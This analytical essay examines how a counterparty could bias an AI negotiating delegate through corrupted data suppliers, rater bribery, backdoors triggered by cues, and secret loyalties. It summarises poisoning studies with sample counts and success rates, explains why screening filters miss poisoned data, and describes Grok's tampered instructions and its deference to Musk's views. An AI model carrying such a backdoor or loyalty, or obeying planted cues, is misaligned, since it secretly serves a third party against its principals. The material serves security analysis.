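The same people often write examples and rate answers. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits lawyers, doctors and other specialists for this work. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about such workers, follows a former journalist under the name Katya. Mercor required her to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people writing questions that a chatbot's users might ask, an ideal answer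 to each, and a list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Her managers called the customer only "the client", so she never learned whose model she was training.

A single rater usually has little influence. Suppose raters compare a reply in which the delegate holds out for 80 with one in which it settles for 75, and 52% of honest raters prefer holding out. If 4% of all raters are bribed to choose the softer reply every time, the majority flips and training starts to reward that reply. But if 70% of honest raters prefer holding out, the counterparty would have to corrupt about 29% of all raters. Bribery could therefore change the result in close calls but rarely in clear ones, unless few people rate the relevant cases. If only three raters understand shipping contracts, any two of them can decide which replies about shipping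 are preferred. The person who writes the raters' guidelines can influence all the raters at once.

The people who build practice environments have a less obvious kind of influence. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe these environments as central to how the leading developers now train models, and cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, lists many companies that build imitations of Slack, Gmail and other office software for models to practice in.

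The builder also decides how to score the model's performance. For the seller with a floor of 60, suppose a simulated buyer accepts 80 in 90% of talks and 75 in 98%. If the score is simply the seller's gain, holding out for 80 earns 0.90 × 20 = 18 points on average, while asking for 75 earns 0.98 × 15 = 14.7. If the builder also deducts 50 points whenever talks collapse, asking for 80 earns 13 points and asking for 75 earns 13.7, so the delegate learns to settle for 75. Any deduction above about 41 points has this effect. A reviewer could easily find the deduction sensible, since firms do lose something when talks fail. But it would make the delegate concede more to every buyer, including competitors of whoever paid for the change.

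A rich counterparty could buy a share of a supplier instead of corrupting it. Hovde describes how Meta paid $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a large seller of training data that had worked for OpenAI, xAI and Google. Some customers then began to doubt Scale's neutrality and looked for other suppliers. Large AI developers can follow such news and switch suppliers, but a firm that buys a finished delegate may not know who supplied the data for it.

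Suppliers also routinely work for rivals. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, *Forbes* found that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. In *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Куликова reported in December 2026 that Mercor's chief executive had confirmed the company has Chinese clients, said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping them copy American models. Mercor wants more of this business, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

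None of this is corrupt, but a supplier could have both the principal and the counterparty as customers in the ordinary course of business. Mercor earned about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from developers of general-purpose models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. It already lists the bank Citi as a client and expects AI startups and large companies to bring in more than those developers by 2028, so a bank and the firms it negotiates with could easily end up using the same supplier.

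### Why an example buys more than a web page

A fine-tuning set may contain a few thousand examples. In a set of 4,000 examples of equal length, each has a weight of one four-thousandth in the average loss that training reduces, while a page in a pretraining dataset the size of CulturaX has a weight of less than a billionth.

A fine-tuning example also shows the model exactly what to do. It can contain a whole negotiation, including the moment when the delegate drops the penalty clause for a parts supplier. An article that calls the supplier punctual leaves the model to infer that no penalty clause is needed.

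Finally, the counterparty can know whose delegate it is influencing. A firm that customizes a delegate knows who its client is and may have seen the client's price limits and past deals. Hovde notes that successful data firms work alongside their customers during parts of training and can learn a good deal about the models. People further down the chain know much less, so a counterparty that bribed Katya would have had to guess whether her answers were being used to train a negotiator or a homework tutor.

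### Three ways to plant a backdoor

The most relevant experiments on compromised suppliers are in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which examines agents that take actions over many steps, as a delegate does. Several of the researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells AI agents to businesses. Earlier work mostly concerned models that only write text. By 2023, according to Boisvert and colleagues, researchers had shown that poisoned training examples could make a model misclassify text or insert chosen terms into its answers. In 2024, *Best-of-Venom*, by Baumgärtner and colleagues, studied poisoned ratings.

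The researchers used two standard sets of tasks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer service for a simulated shop or airline, looking up accounts and changing orders. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on imitation websites. In both, the backdoor made the agent send private information to an outside server when the trigger appeared, then continue its work. They tried three ways of planting the backdoor.

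An attacker can pose as a data seller and supply recordings in which an agent encounters the trigger and leaks the information. Or the attacker can publish a free base model that already contains the backdoor and wait for a developer to fine-tune it on clean data. Finally, an attacker can corrupt training examples as they are recorded. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model use websites and software, record what it does, and train a cheaper model on the recordings. An attacker who controls one of those websites can hide instructions there that make the teacher misbehave, which puts the misbehavior into the training set without the attacker touching the dataset.

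| Entry point | Tasks | Poisoned share | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied data | Customer service | 100 examples, 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Supplied data | Web errands | 454 examples, 1% | 99.1% |
| Compromised base model | Customer service | 50% when the attacker trained it, then up to 5,000 clean examples | Over 90% |
| Compromised base model | Web errands | 25% when the attacker trained it, then clean examples | 100% |
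| Recording environment | Customer service | 200 examples, 5% | 100% |
| Recording environment | Web errands | 1,242 examples, 2.3% | 91.7% |

The attack took about 100 fine-tuning examples, which is not very different from the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor in pretraining. But their trigger only made a model write gibberish, while the fine-tuning examples taught an agent to pick out the right data, send it to the right address and finish the customer's order. So fine-tuning may not reduce the number of examples an attacker needs, but each example can teach a model much more.

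The effect in customer service had a sharp threshold. With 40 poisoned examples the backdoor never worked, with 80 it worked about 1% of the time, and with 100 it almost always worked. A briber probably couldn't tell in advance where the threshold lay for somebody else's model, and one who paid for too few examples would have got nothing.

The backdoors didn't make the agents worse at their jobs, so a client that judged an agent by its results would have been satisfied with the supplier. Agents trained on recordings from the compromised environments completed about 44% of the customer-service tasks, compared with 23% before any fine-tuning, and 16% of the web errands, compared with under 1%.

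Screening the data beforehand didn't help much either. Boisvert and colleagues ran the poisoned datasets through four models designed to flag harmful content. With supplied data, none caught more than 7.8% of the poisoned examples, and the one that caught the most in customer service also flagged over half of the harmless ones. One model did much better on the web recordings, where the hidden instructions remained in the text, catching 69.3% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms.

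The researchers calculate that 372 poisoned web examples would still have got past that screener, and argue that this is enough because 225 was the smallest number with any effect. But 372 may be too few for the attack to work well, and they didn't train a model on the screened data to find out. A good filter might have weakened this attack considerably.

In the web errands, the agent leaked its user's goal. A seller's delegate that did the same could send its price floor to the buyer. The experiment doesn't show that an attacker could as easily teach an agent to concede 5 on the price to a particular buyer, which takes more judgment. Such a concession would be harder to detect, though, because the client's technicians might notice messages to an unknown address but couldn't tell a bad concession from a reasonable one by reading a log.

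The models, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families, were also small and are now old. Larger size didn't protect them. When 5% of the examples were poisoned, the backdoor worked 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. But the researchers only trained models to imitate examples, and many developers follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model practices for reward. Boisvert and colleagues expect the backdoor to survive this, because the agent still completes its tasks and earns its reward. This seems right for a backdoor that makes the agent leak information. One that makes it concede on price would lower the reward, so reinforcement learning might remove it, but only if the trigger came up during that training.

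The attack on recording environments has an especially simple counterpart in negotiation. If a maker of purchasing software trains its delegate on records of past negotiations, counterparties have helped write the training data. Training normally teaches a model to imitate only the delegate's side, so a seller can't implant a concession just by asking for it. But if the seller manipulates today's delegate into conceding, and the developer keeps that conversation as a good example, the next version may learn to concede more readily. In the experiments, the agents already obeyed the hidden instructions 17% of the time in customer service and 41% in web errands before fine-tuning. Training on the teacher's recordings raised these rates to 100% and 92%.

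Bribing whoever assembles the writers' work into the final dataset would probably make more sense than bribing a writer. If a dialogue takes three hours to write, 100 of them would occupy one writer for more than seven full working weeks, and the project might end before then. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined it. The person assembling the dataset could alter 100 dialogues much faster, and could do it after the reviewers had finished with them.

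### Who would try it

*AI Integrity*, a policy report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026) on hidden tampering with AI models, describes four kinds of attacker. It treats states as the most likely, because they have money, skilled hackers and a record of sabotaging important technology, though exposure would harm them diplomatically. Insiders, who come next, already have legitimate access and may act for a foreign intelligence service, out of conviction or over a grievance. Terrorist organizations might also try, but probably with cruder methods such as poisoning public data. The fourth kind is an AI system with goals of its own that interferes with the training of its successor.

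Their account of access mostly supports the case for approaching a supplier. They call poisoning public text a "spray and pray" operation. Most fine-tuning data is private, so poisoning it requires an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that pass them. They also think developers probably check fine-tuning data less carefully than web text. This is a plausible guess, since people tend to trust what they have paid for. They recommend extra scrutiny of data from outside firms such as Scale AI.

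"Insider" has to include people with no access to the developer's systems, such as the data seller in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues or the owner of a booby-trapped website. Banerjee and Aarne themselves mention an exception that requires no access at all. Some developers train their models on users' reactions, so an attacker could repeatedly prompt a chatbot for biased answers and give them a thumbs-up. A counterparty could do this as an ordinary customer, although its ratings would be diluted by those of millions of other users.

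Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers have less authority, but they handle the data and the weights directly and attract less attention.

They don't count financially motivated groups among the main threats, because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. Their best counterexample is an attacker who buys certain shares, then makes financial models too optimistic about them. They think this would not earn enough, because nobody can predict how much a model will sway actual trades, regulators watch for unusual trades, and the timing is difficult.

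These objections are weaker when the attacker is a counterparty in a negotiation. If a delegate can conclude deals, its judgments directly affect the prices, and the counterparty profits through an ordinary contract instead of a suspicious trade. A company that sells a principal $500 million of steel a year would gain $25 million a year from a price 5% higher. Banerjee and Aarne are probably right about criminal gangs, which have no such contract to profit from. But their argument doesn't rule out a large commercial seller, and a state negotiating a treaty is already at the top of their list.

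### What has actually happened

There appears to be no recorded case of anyone bribing a supplier to bias a model. Hovde warns that a foreign competitor could poison data through a supplier, but reports no instance of it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a real attack that involved no supplier, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories and the text later weakened the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such bribery doesn't happen, because a successful bribe would look like ordinary fine-tuning from the outside.

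In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the code collected passwords and other credentials until it was discovered and removed within hours. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples.

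Meta quickly suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and a class action followed over the exposure of more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta had still not returned in July. Yet Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year was 70% higher than a year earlier, 茄子 reports, and by July it was discussing an investment that would double its valuation to $20 billion. Losing a customer like Meta is a real deterrent against selling out to a counterparty, but the breach was far from ruinous for Mercor.

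All the reports concern stolen data, and none mentions altered training examples. The theft matters here mainly because it could make tampering easier. Unconfirmed reports said the hackers may have obtained customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. A counterparty with that information would know which examples were going into which model. Stolen credentials might also let an intruder change files, not just copy them. An intruder who had changed 100 dialogues would have good reason to stay quiet, unlike an extortionist, who announces a theft to get paid.

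The best-known insider incident involved a chatbot's instructions rather than its training. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball salaries and the name of a streaming service. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions that Grok reads before answering, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company required a review of such changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes it as saying that the process "was circumvented in this incident".

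That February, Grok had briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for an unapproved change. After the May incident, xAI promised to introduce stricter checks, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish Grok's instructions so that outsiders could comment on changes. It didn't say what had happened to the people responsible.

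These are xAI's own explanations, and nothing in them suggests that anybody paid for the changes. They show that one person with the right access could change what a widely used system told the public, despite a review procedure. This happened twice within a few months. Users noticed in May because the answers were absurd. An employee of a company that sells delegates could add a line asking for slightly more flexibility with a certain supplier, and no user would have a reason to complain. Such a line is quicker to add than a change in training, but anyone who reads the instructions can find and delete it.

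### Corrupt firms, corrupt employees and hacked suppliers

Suppose a principal discovers that 100 of its delegate's training dialogues teach the delegate to give way to one steel company. Either the firm that sold the dialogues was corrupt, or one of its employees was, or somebody broke into its systems. The dialogues might look identical in all three cases, so the principal needs other evidence to know whom to hold responsible.

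A corrupt firm keeps the records that would incriminate it and can rewrite them, so an investigator would do better to talk to former staff or look at the firm's dealings with the steel company, such as a consulting contract with no visible work. Several people probably knew, because managers had to tell someone to change the dialogues. The principal, or the software maker that bought the data, would presumably have a strong claim against the firm for fraud or breach of contract, and the firm may have enough money to pay.

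When a single employee took the money, the employer is also a victim and has good reason to help. Its logs may connect all 100 dialogues to one account, and monitoring software of the kind Mercor requires may show the employee making the changes. Prosecuting the employee could be hard. Banerjee and Aarne point out that American economic espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but that other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as they know, no court has tested whether that act covers employees who use their authorized access to corrupt a model. Commercial bribery laws might cover the payment itself.

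A hacked supplier may still have its original dialogues, which would differ from those in the delivered dataset, and its systems may show logins at strange hours or from unfamiliar places. Its liability would presumably depend on how careful it had been. Mercor could point out that the same malicious code hit thousands of other companies. The lawsuit against Mercor concerns exposed personal data, which is much easier to demonstrate than a worse bargain. A principal suing over a price of 75 would have to persuade a court that a delegate nobody had tampered with would have got 80.

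Investigators could also mistake a hacked employee for a corrupt one, or the reverse. If a hacker logs in with a stolen password, the records point to the employee who owned it, and a corrupt employee can claim that the password was stolen. Signed records of every change to the data would narrow down when the dialogues were added and through whose account, but they wouldn't show who was using the account. They also wouldn't prove that the steel company was responsible, since a competitor could have planted the dialogues to discredit it.

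## What can be implanted: a general tilt, a concession on cue, a standing loyalty

A counterparty that can influence a delegate's training could make the delegate favor the counterparty slightly, concede when a certain cue appears, or secretly work for the counterparty. These options require different advance knowledge of the deal, and some have much better experimental support than others.

### Two scales

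*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) places secret loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes. Activation breadth describes when the loyalty operates. At the narrow end, the model acts only on a trigger the attacker has defined, and at the broad end, it continuously judges for itself whether to act. Action breadth describes what the model does, from a single act fixed in advance to anything it thinks would help.

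The scales also work for simpler implants. A tilt is always active, but the model only makes slightly skewed judgments and doesn't choose actions on anyone's behalf. The table applies the scales to the sale with a range of 60 to 100, where an honest delegate would settle at about 80 and the buyer has paid for the influence.

| Implant | When it operates | Freedom of action | Likely result | What the buyer must know in advance |
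|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | Always | Little | 75 | The name it will negotiate under, and which models sellers are likely to use |
| Concession on cue | After the cue | Little | 65 after the cue, 80 otherwise | What the deal will be about, and roughly where the seller's floor will be |
| Standing loyalty | Whenever the model sees an opportunity | Great | Perhaps 80, with delivery dates and an arbitration clause that suit the buyer | Whom the delegate should serve |

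### From a good opinion to a lower price

Suppose seeded articles have taught a model that a certain buyer watches its costs closely and never pays more than 90, when the buyer's true limit is 100. A seller's delegate built on that model doesn't know the true limit. If it aims for an even split between its own floor of 60 and the limit *L* that it believes in, it asks for (60 + *L*)/2, which is 75 instead of the 80 it would ask for if it knew the true limit. The delegate bargains as hard and as competently as before, but from a false premise, so anyone who read its reasoning would find nothing wrong with the logic.

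Other beliefs affect the terms rather than the price. A delegate that believes the buyer always pays on time has less reason to ask for a deposit. It might also go easier on a party it rates highly, as some people do with firms they admire. Flattering articles depend mostly on this leniency, which a good opinion doesn't guarantee. Waight and colleagues showed that training text can make a model describe a government more favorably, but they didn't measure whether it also makes the model concede more.

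Several studies have found that models' stated opinions are a poor guide to their behavior. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites GPT-4o, which strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but doesn't systematically favor men when selecting people for those jobs. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries or policy. A single ranking per model and subject predicted about 94% of held-out choices, and almost 99% of those about religion. The models' preferences were very consistent but didn't become incentives. A delegate might reliably rank one religious community above another and still bargain equally hard with both.

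*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in strategic games. The models favored their own payoffs more, and showed less concern for others and for the environment, than their answers to direct questions suggested.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), however, found that models have hidden preferences for particular sources of information. These preferences can strongly influence a model's decisions, sometimes completely overriding the content of the information, and simple instructions often fail to cancel them. If models have similar preferences among trading partners, a principal may not be able to remove the tilt by telling the delegate to treat all buyers alike.

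The results may differ partly because a concession costs somebody money, while a model gives up nothing by trusting a favorite source. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) directly tested whether favoritism changes when agents have something to give up. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds allocating points. When giving points away required no sacrifice, most models clearly favored their own group. When agents could keep the points instead, the effect of the group label fell in all twelve models that had shown one, from a median of about 6 points out of 10 to about 2.

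If opinions about companies behave similarly, a counterparty that measured its tilt by asking the model which buyer it preferred would greatly overestimate the influence it had bought. The comparison is imperfect because the agents in the experiment gave up their own points, while a delegate gives up its principal's money. It is unclear whether models are equally careful with both.

The same study suggests that a counterparty's conduct during the talks could matter more than anything published about it. After agents had seen how others behaved, favoritism reached 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of 15 models, mainly because agents conformed to the behavior they observed. When a model could track individual reputations, these overrode the group label. If seeded articles describe a buyer as generous but it opens at 61, it may lose the benefit of the articles with its first message.

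*Kiss up, Kick down* (2024) did link a model's impression of its opponent to what it conceded. The experiment gave bargaining models pictures to represent themselves and their opponents, and GPT-4o tended to accept lower offers when the opponent's picture looked more aggressive. The model is now old, and a picture is a crude substitute for a reputation. But the opponent benefited from looking tough, which fits the arithmetic above, where the buyer gains 5 from a reputation for never paying more than 90. A counterparty that pays for articles about itself may therefore gain more from articles that describe it as tough than from ones that describe it as kind.

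It could also publish its own preferences. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told model negotiators what the other side valued. The models understood this accurately and early, but it didn't reliably improve their results. They often moved toward what the other side wanted without getting something they valued in return, and sellers were more accommodating overall. If models respond the same way to preferences they learned about in training, a buyer could gain from articles that simply explain how much it cares about early delivery.

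A supplier that fine-tunes the delegate can train its bargaining directly, without working through its beliefs. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer's agent with 30 billion parameters, trained by rewarding good bargains. Against a seller that begged for a better price, it kept about 70% of the available gains in the deals it closed. If the seller would accept as little as 60 and the buyer would pay up to 100, that would mean a price of 72. On the study's overall measure of economic results, the agent scored 0.70, compared with 0.38 for the strongest commercial model tested.

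The researchers openly trained this agent to serve its own side, but a supplier that rewarded worse bargains could presumably teach a model to accept less.

A tilt through public text is plausible, but its effect on price, which matters most, is unproven. Its main advantage is that the counterparty doesn't have to predict the deal. The same reputation for paying no more than 90 could help the counterparty in hundreds of purchases.

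### A concession that the counterparty can switch on

A counterparty that has planted a backdoor in the delegate can easily get the cue in front of it, which is harder for attackers in many other settings. The counterparty writes half of the conversation and supplies draft contracts, product descriptions and other documents that the delegate has to read. It can send the cue while the price is still open and leave it out whenever it suspects a test.

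A counterparty's messages can do considerable harm even when nobody has tampered with the delegate. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models that bargained for users. When the counterparty put instructions to the delegate in its messages, the rate of breaches, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, rose by 16 percentage points. Claims of urgency or authority had almost no effect. A principal who reads the transcript can find an inserted instruction, but a planted cue might look like any other phrase in a business letter.

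The idea of an opponent delivering the cue goes back at least to *BACKDOORL* (2021), which planted failures in agents that play two-player games. The opponent triggered the failure by making certain moves, without any access to the agent's software. Losing a game usually takes a series of bad moves, but the cue is over quickly and the agent's memory of it fades, so *BACKDOORL* made the agent fail soon after the cue. The same difficulty applies to bargaining. A delegate that also failed soon after the cue might accept 61 in its next message, and its principal would be more likely to ask why.

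Experiments with shopping agents are closer to commerce. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024), researchers made an agent favor Adidas when a user asked for sneakers. On 200 other requests, it recommended the brand no more than about 1% of the time. When they widened the cue to include other clothing, the attack generally worked less often, but still more than 60% of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes BadAgent, an experiment in which a cue in an agent's surroundings made it buy a product the attacker had chosen.

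Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, made agents buy the most expensive item in a simulated online shop, whatever the user had asked for. The attack had several planted steps, each with its own cue, and the cues had to appear in the right order. Across four models and 393 test cases, the agents took the planted steps between 97% and 100% of the time on average. When only some of the cues appeared, they almost never took them. For an image-based version, the paper gives two different success rates for the final step, 100% and 75%.

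Qiu and colleagues emphasize that the backdoor made agents better at their ordinary work. One model in particular completed 68% of its normal shopping tasks with the backdoor, compared with 56% after similar training without it. But two of the others did worse than their cleanly trained versions. One of them, Llama 3.1, completed only 3% of its normal tasks yet took the planted steps 97% of the time. It had apparently learned a specific route through the shop, which takes much less skill than bargaining badly on purpose.

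A buyer's delegate that always chose the most expensive option would pay close to 100 where an honest one would pay 80, so the result is relevant to sellers. However, the shop's prices were fixed, and there were no counteroffers. The attackers in the study also controlled the agents' entire training, as a corrupt firm that customizes delegates could, but a single bribed data writer could not.

*Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to negotiation because it tests whether a planted aim can last through a conversation. The paper lists negotiation among the uses of proactive dialogue systems but includes no bargaining task. Its main experiments concern psychological counseling, where the backdoor made a model steer distressed users toward medication. In tutoring, it made the model endorse a student's wrong answer.

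The simplest version only had to name a particular antidepressant in the reply after the cue. It did so 8% to 19% of the time with 100 poisoned dialogues, depending on the model and dataset, and 82% to 92% of the time with 500. Those 500 dialogues made up nearly a tenth of the larger dataset and about a sixth of the smaller one, so a bribed writer would have trouble contributing that many unnoticed. The paper gives the share of poisoned data as under 0.6% because it counts only the altered replies, not whole dialogues.

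Leading the user to the drug over three fixed stages was harder. With 500 dialogues, the full sequence succeeded 57% to 66% of the time. In the third version, the model conversed freely with a simulated user for 15 exchanges. The researchers counted any reply that steered the user toward professional assessment or treatment, and 75% to 93% of the model's replies did so.

That range is misleading on its own, because a counselor often has good reason to suggest professional help. Xia and colleagues gave the same conversation histories to a model without the backdoor, and it steered the user in the same direction in 43% to 67% of its replies. The backdoor therefore added between 8 and 50 percentage points, and its effect shrank as the conversation went on. In one setting the difference fell from 56 points in the first three exchanges to 5 in the last five, and in another it disappeared.

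The difference shrank partly because the clean model became more likely to recommend treatment once the conversation had turned to it. A similar effect in a negotiation would help the counterparty, because the backdoor would only need to work for the first few offers. A delegate that has already offered 65 can't easily return to 80, so a clean model that took over at that point would also settle near 65.

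Nobody appears to have demonstrated a planted bargaining concession. Researchers have separately made agents make bad purchases on cue, lose to an opponent that makes certain moves, and steer a conversation for several exchanges. Combining these behaviors seems feasible, especially for a crude drop in price. It is much less certain that a delegate could be trained to lower its price from 80 to 65 while giving reasons that satisfy its principal, and no experiment has measured how many training examples that would take.

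### A loyalty that can handle unforeseen deals

To plant a concession on cue, a counterparty has to anticipate the deal, which is sometimes impossible. For example, two religious communities might one day negotiate over shared land, schools and the wording of a joint declaration. If one compromises the other's delegate years earlier, it can't know which of these will matter most. If the delegate has a standing loyalty, it can work that out itself. It can then keep the headline terms even and give way on a definition in the declaration that will decide later disputes.

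The loyalty may need no cue. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a model that always pursues a hidden goal, such as advancing a certain person's interests, and does so with full strategic awareness. The beneficiary doesn't have to take part in the negotiation. For example, a delegate secretly loyal to an investor could favor whichever supplier the investor owns.

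But the delegate has to do much more by itself. It must recognize the beneficiary, perhaps behind a subsidiary's name, work out what the beneficiary would want from this deal, and judge how much it can concede without causing suspicion. Experiments have covered only a small part of this. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the first narrow secret loyalties built for study, which operate only under specific conditions. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* reports that such a loyalty spread to more kinds of action in one very small model.

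### How hard would a loyalty be to instill?

Researchers disagree about how much training a broad loyalty would take. Some expect it to take a lot because a loyalty is more complex than an ordinary backdoor. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents taught a model only to produce gibberish when it saw a cue. A loyalty has to work in deals as different as a steel contract, a lease and a treaty, and the training examples can't cover every kind. The model has to learn a general aim from a limited number of cases, and developers already struggle to instill the aims they want.

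The reply is that most of this knowledge is already in the model. A large language model has learned who runs the major governments and companies, what they want, and how somebody secretly working for them would behave. If its instructions told it to favor a certain government in secret, it could work out much of what to do without further training. It was also trained on many texts by advertisers, lobbyists and propagandists who were hiding an interest. On this view, training only has to select a pattern the model has already learned well, which might take few examples.

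Some experimental evidence supports the reply. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a study in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film, though they had never trained it to do so. It drew those goals from what it had already learned about the films.

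Skeptics answer that a model can know how a loyal agent would behave without being disposed to behave that way. The developer has trained the model extensively to help whoever it works for, and a few examples may not overcome that training in situations unlike the examples. Playing a film character is also easier than pursuing somebody's interests through a long negotiation, where the model has to decide at each point whether a concession is worth the risk.

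Attempts to instill open loyalty lend the skeptics some support. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tried to keep agents loyal to the people they openly represented when another party pushed back. It used special instructions, training smaller models to imitate a well-instructed one, and reinforcement learning. With each method, agents that leaked less to the other party also refused reasonable requests more often. This suggests that instilling loyalty takes more than telling a model whom to serve.

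A disloyal delegate has an easier task than a loyal one, though. It only has to give things away to a party that wants them, without resisting pressure or extracting anything from an unwilling opponent. Cosentino and colleagues found that model negotiators already identify what the other side values and often concede it for too little. The difficult part would be keeping the concessions small and explaining them well.

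The reply also depends on who the beneficiary is. A model's ordinary training data covers the interests of China or a large oil company, but it may contain almost nothing about a mid-sized parts supplier. Someone would have to train the model on who the supplier is and what it wants before the model could serve it in an unforeseen deal, while a large state or a world religion would need much less added.

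Both sides may therefore be right about different cases. A few examples might create a general preference for a famous party, while careful, strategic service to an obscure one would take many more. Nobody seems to have trained the same model both ways and compared how many examples each takes. Forethought still lists the feasibility of different attacks as something for researchers to test.

### The model that consulted Elon Musk's views

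Kwon and colleagues point to a leading deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 systematically consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behavior, called it unintended, and said it happened because the model could identify xAI as its maker.

If xAI's account is correct, this wasn't a secret loyalty, because nobody implanted it deliberately. It does support the argument that models need little instruction about the parties, since Grok apparently connected itself to its owner without anyone teaching it to. Looking up Musk's opinions is very different from giving him money, and there is no evidence that Grok ever did anything comparable in a negotiation. Even so, a firm about to bargain with one of Musk's companies would have good reason to choose a delegate built on another developer's model.

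### What could go wrong for the counterparty

A planted concession can fire by accident. In the open-ended counseling experiments by Xia and colleagues, the rate of unintended firing rose with the amount of poisoned data, reaching between 1.4% and 2.3% at the largest amount. A delegate that fired in 2% of 1,000 ordinary sales would sell 20 times at 65 to buyers who had not paid for the concession. This would cost its principal 300 in total and leave strange results for an auditor to examine. The near-zero rates in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues show that some backdoors are much more precise.

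An innocent party might also use the cue by chance. A rare cue makes this unlikely but may look odd in a transcript. An ordinary phrase looks harmless but will eventually appear in someone else's message. The training can also change how the model behaves when the cue is absent. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* compared models that had simple backdoors with cleanly trained ones, using tests that did not involve the cue. Accuracy hardly changed on three standard tests, but on a fourth, which measures truthfulness, the change ranged from −7.5 to +10 percentage points. A client might therefore notice that the model had changed.

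A standing loyalty could spread in a different way, from its intended beneficiary to others like it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who trains a model to favor North Korea's leader on a few subjects and gets one that supports authoritarian governments in general. Similarly, a steel company might pay for a delegate that favors all steel companies, including its competitors. The essay considers this unlikely to be much of an obstacle to attackers, because the loyalties implanted in two recent experiments stayed within their intended limits. But one of these experiments, by Lamerton and Roger, tested a deliberately narrow loyalty, so it is weak evidence about a broad one, which has more room to spread.

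Other people may discover the cue. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), a study of backdoors in game-playing agents, points out that any opponent who knows about the backdoor can exploit it. The counterparty would have paid for a concession that its competitors could use for free. Each use also leaves the cue in the principal's transcripts, where a comparison of the unusually cheap sales might reveal a shared phrase.

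The person who planted the backdoor also knows the cue, and could sell it to someone else or threaten to reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne list criminal prosecution as the consequence for an insider who is caught, and one facing prison would have a strong reason to name whoever paid.

The concession may also be wrong for the eventual deal. Suppose the buyer has trained the seller's delegate to accept 65, and the seller's costs then rise until its floor is 90. A sale at 65 would now be an obvious loss, and the seller's other software might block it. If the market falls instead and the buyer can pay no more than 60, the concession is worthless. Training the delegate to settle for 15 less than it otherwise would is more flexible, but it can also fail. If the range narrows to between 60 and 80, a delegate that would otherwise split it evenly at 70 would settle for 55, which is below the seller's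 floor.

A cue that switches on a loyalty would avoid this problem. The delegate would behave honestly until it saw the cue, then use its own judgment about what to concede. This would probably be the most attractive implant for a counterparty facing a single important negotiation. But the loyalty would be difficult to instill, and somebody could find the cue.

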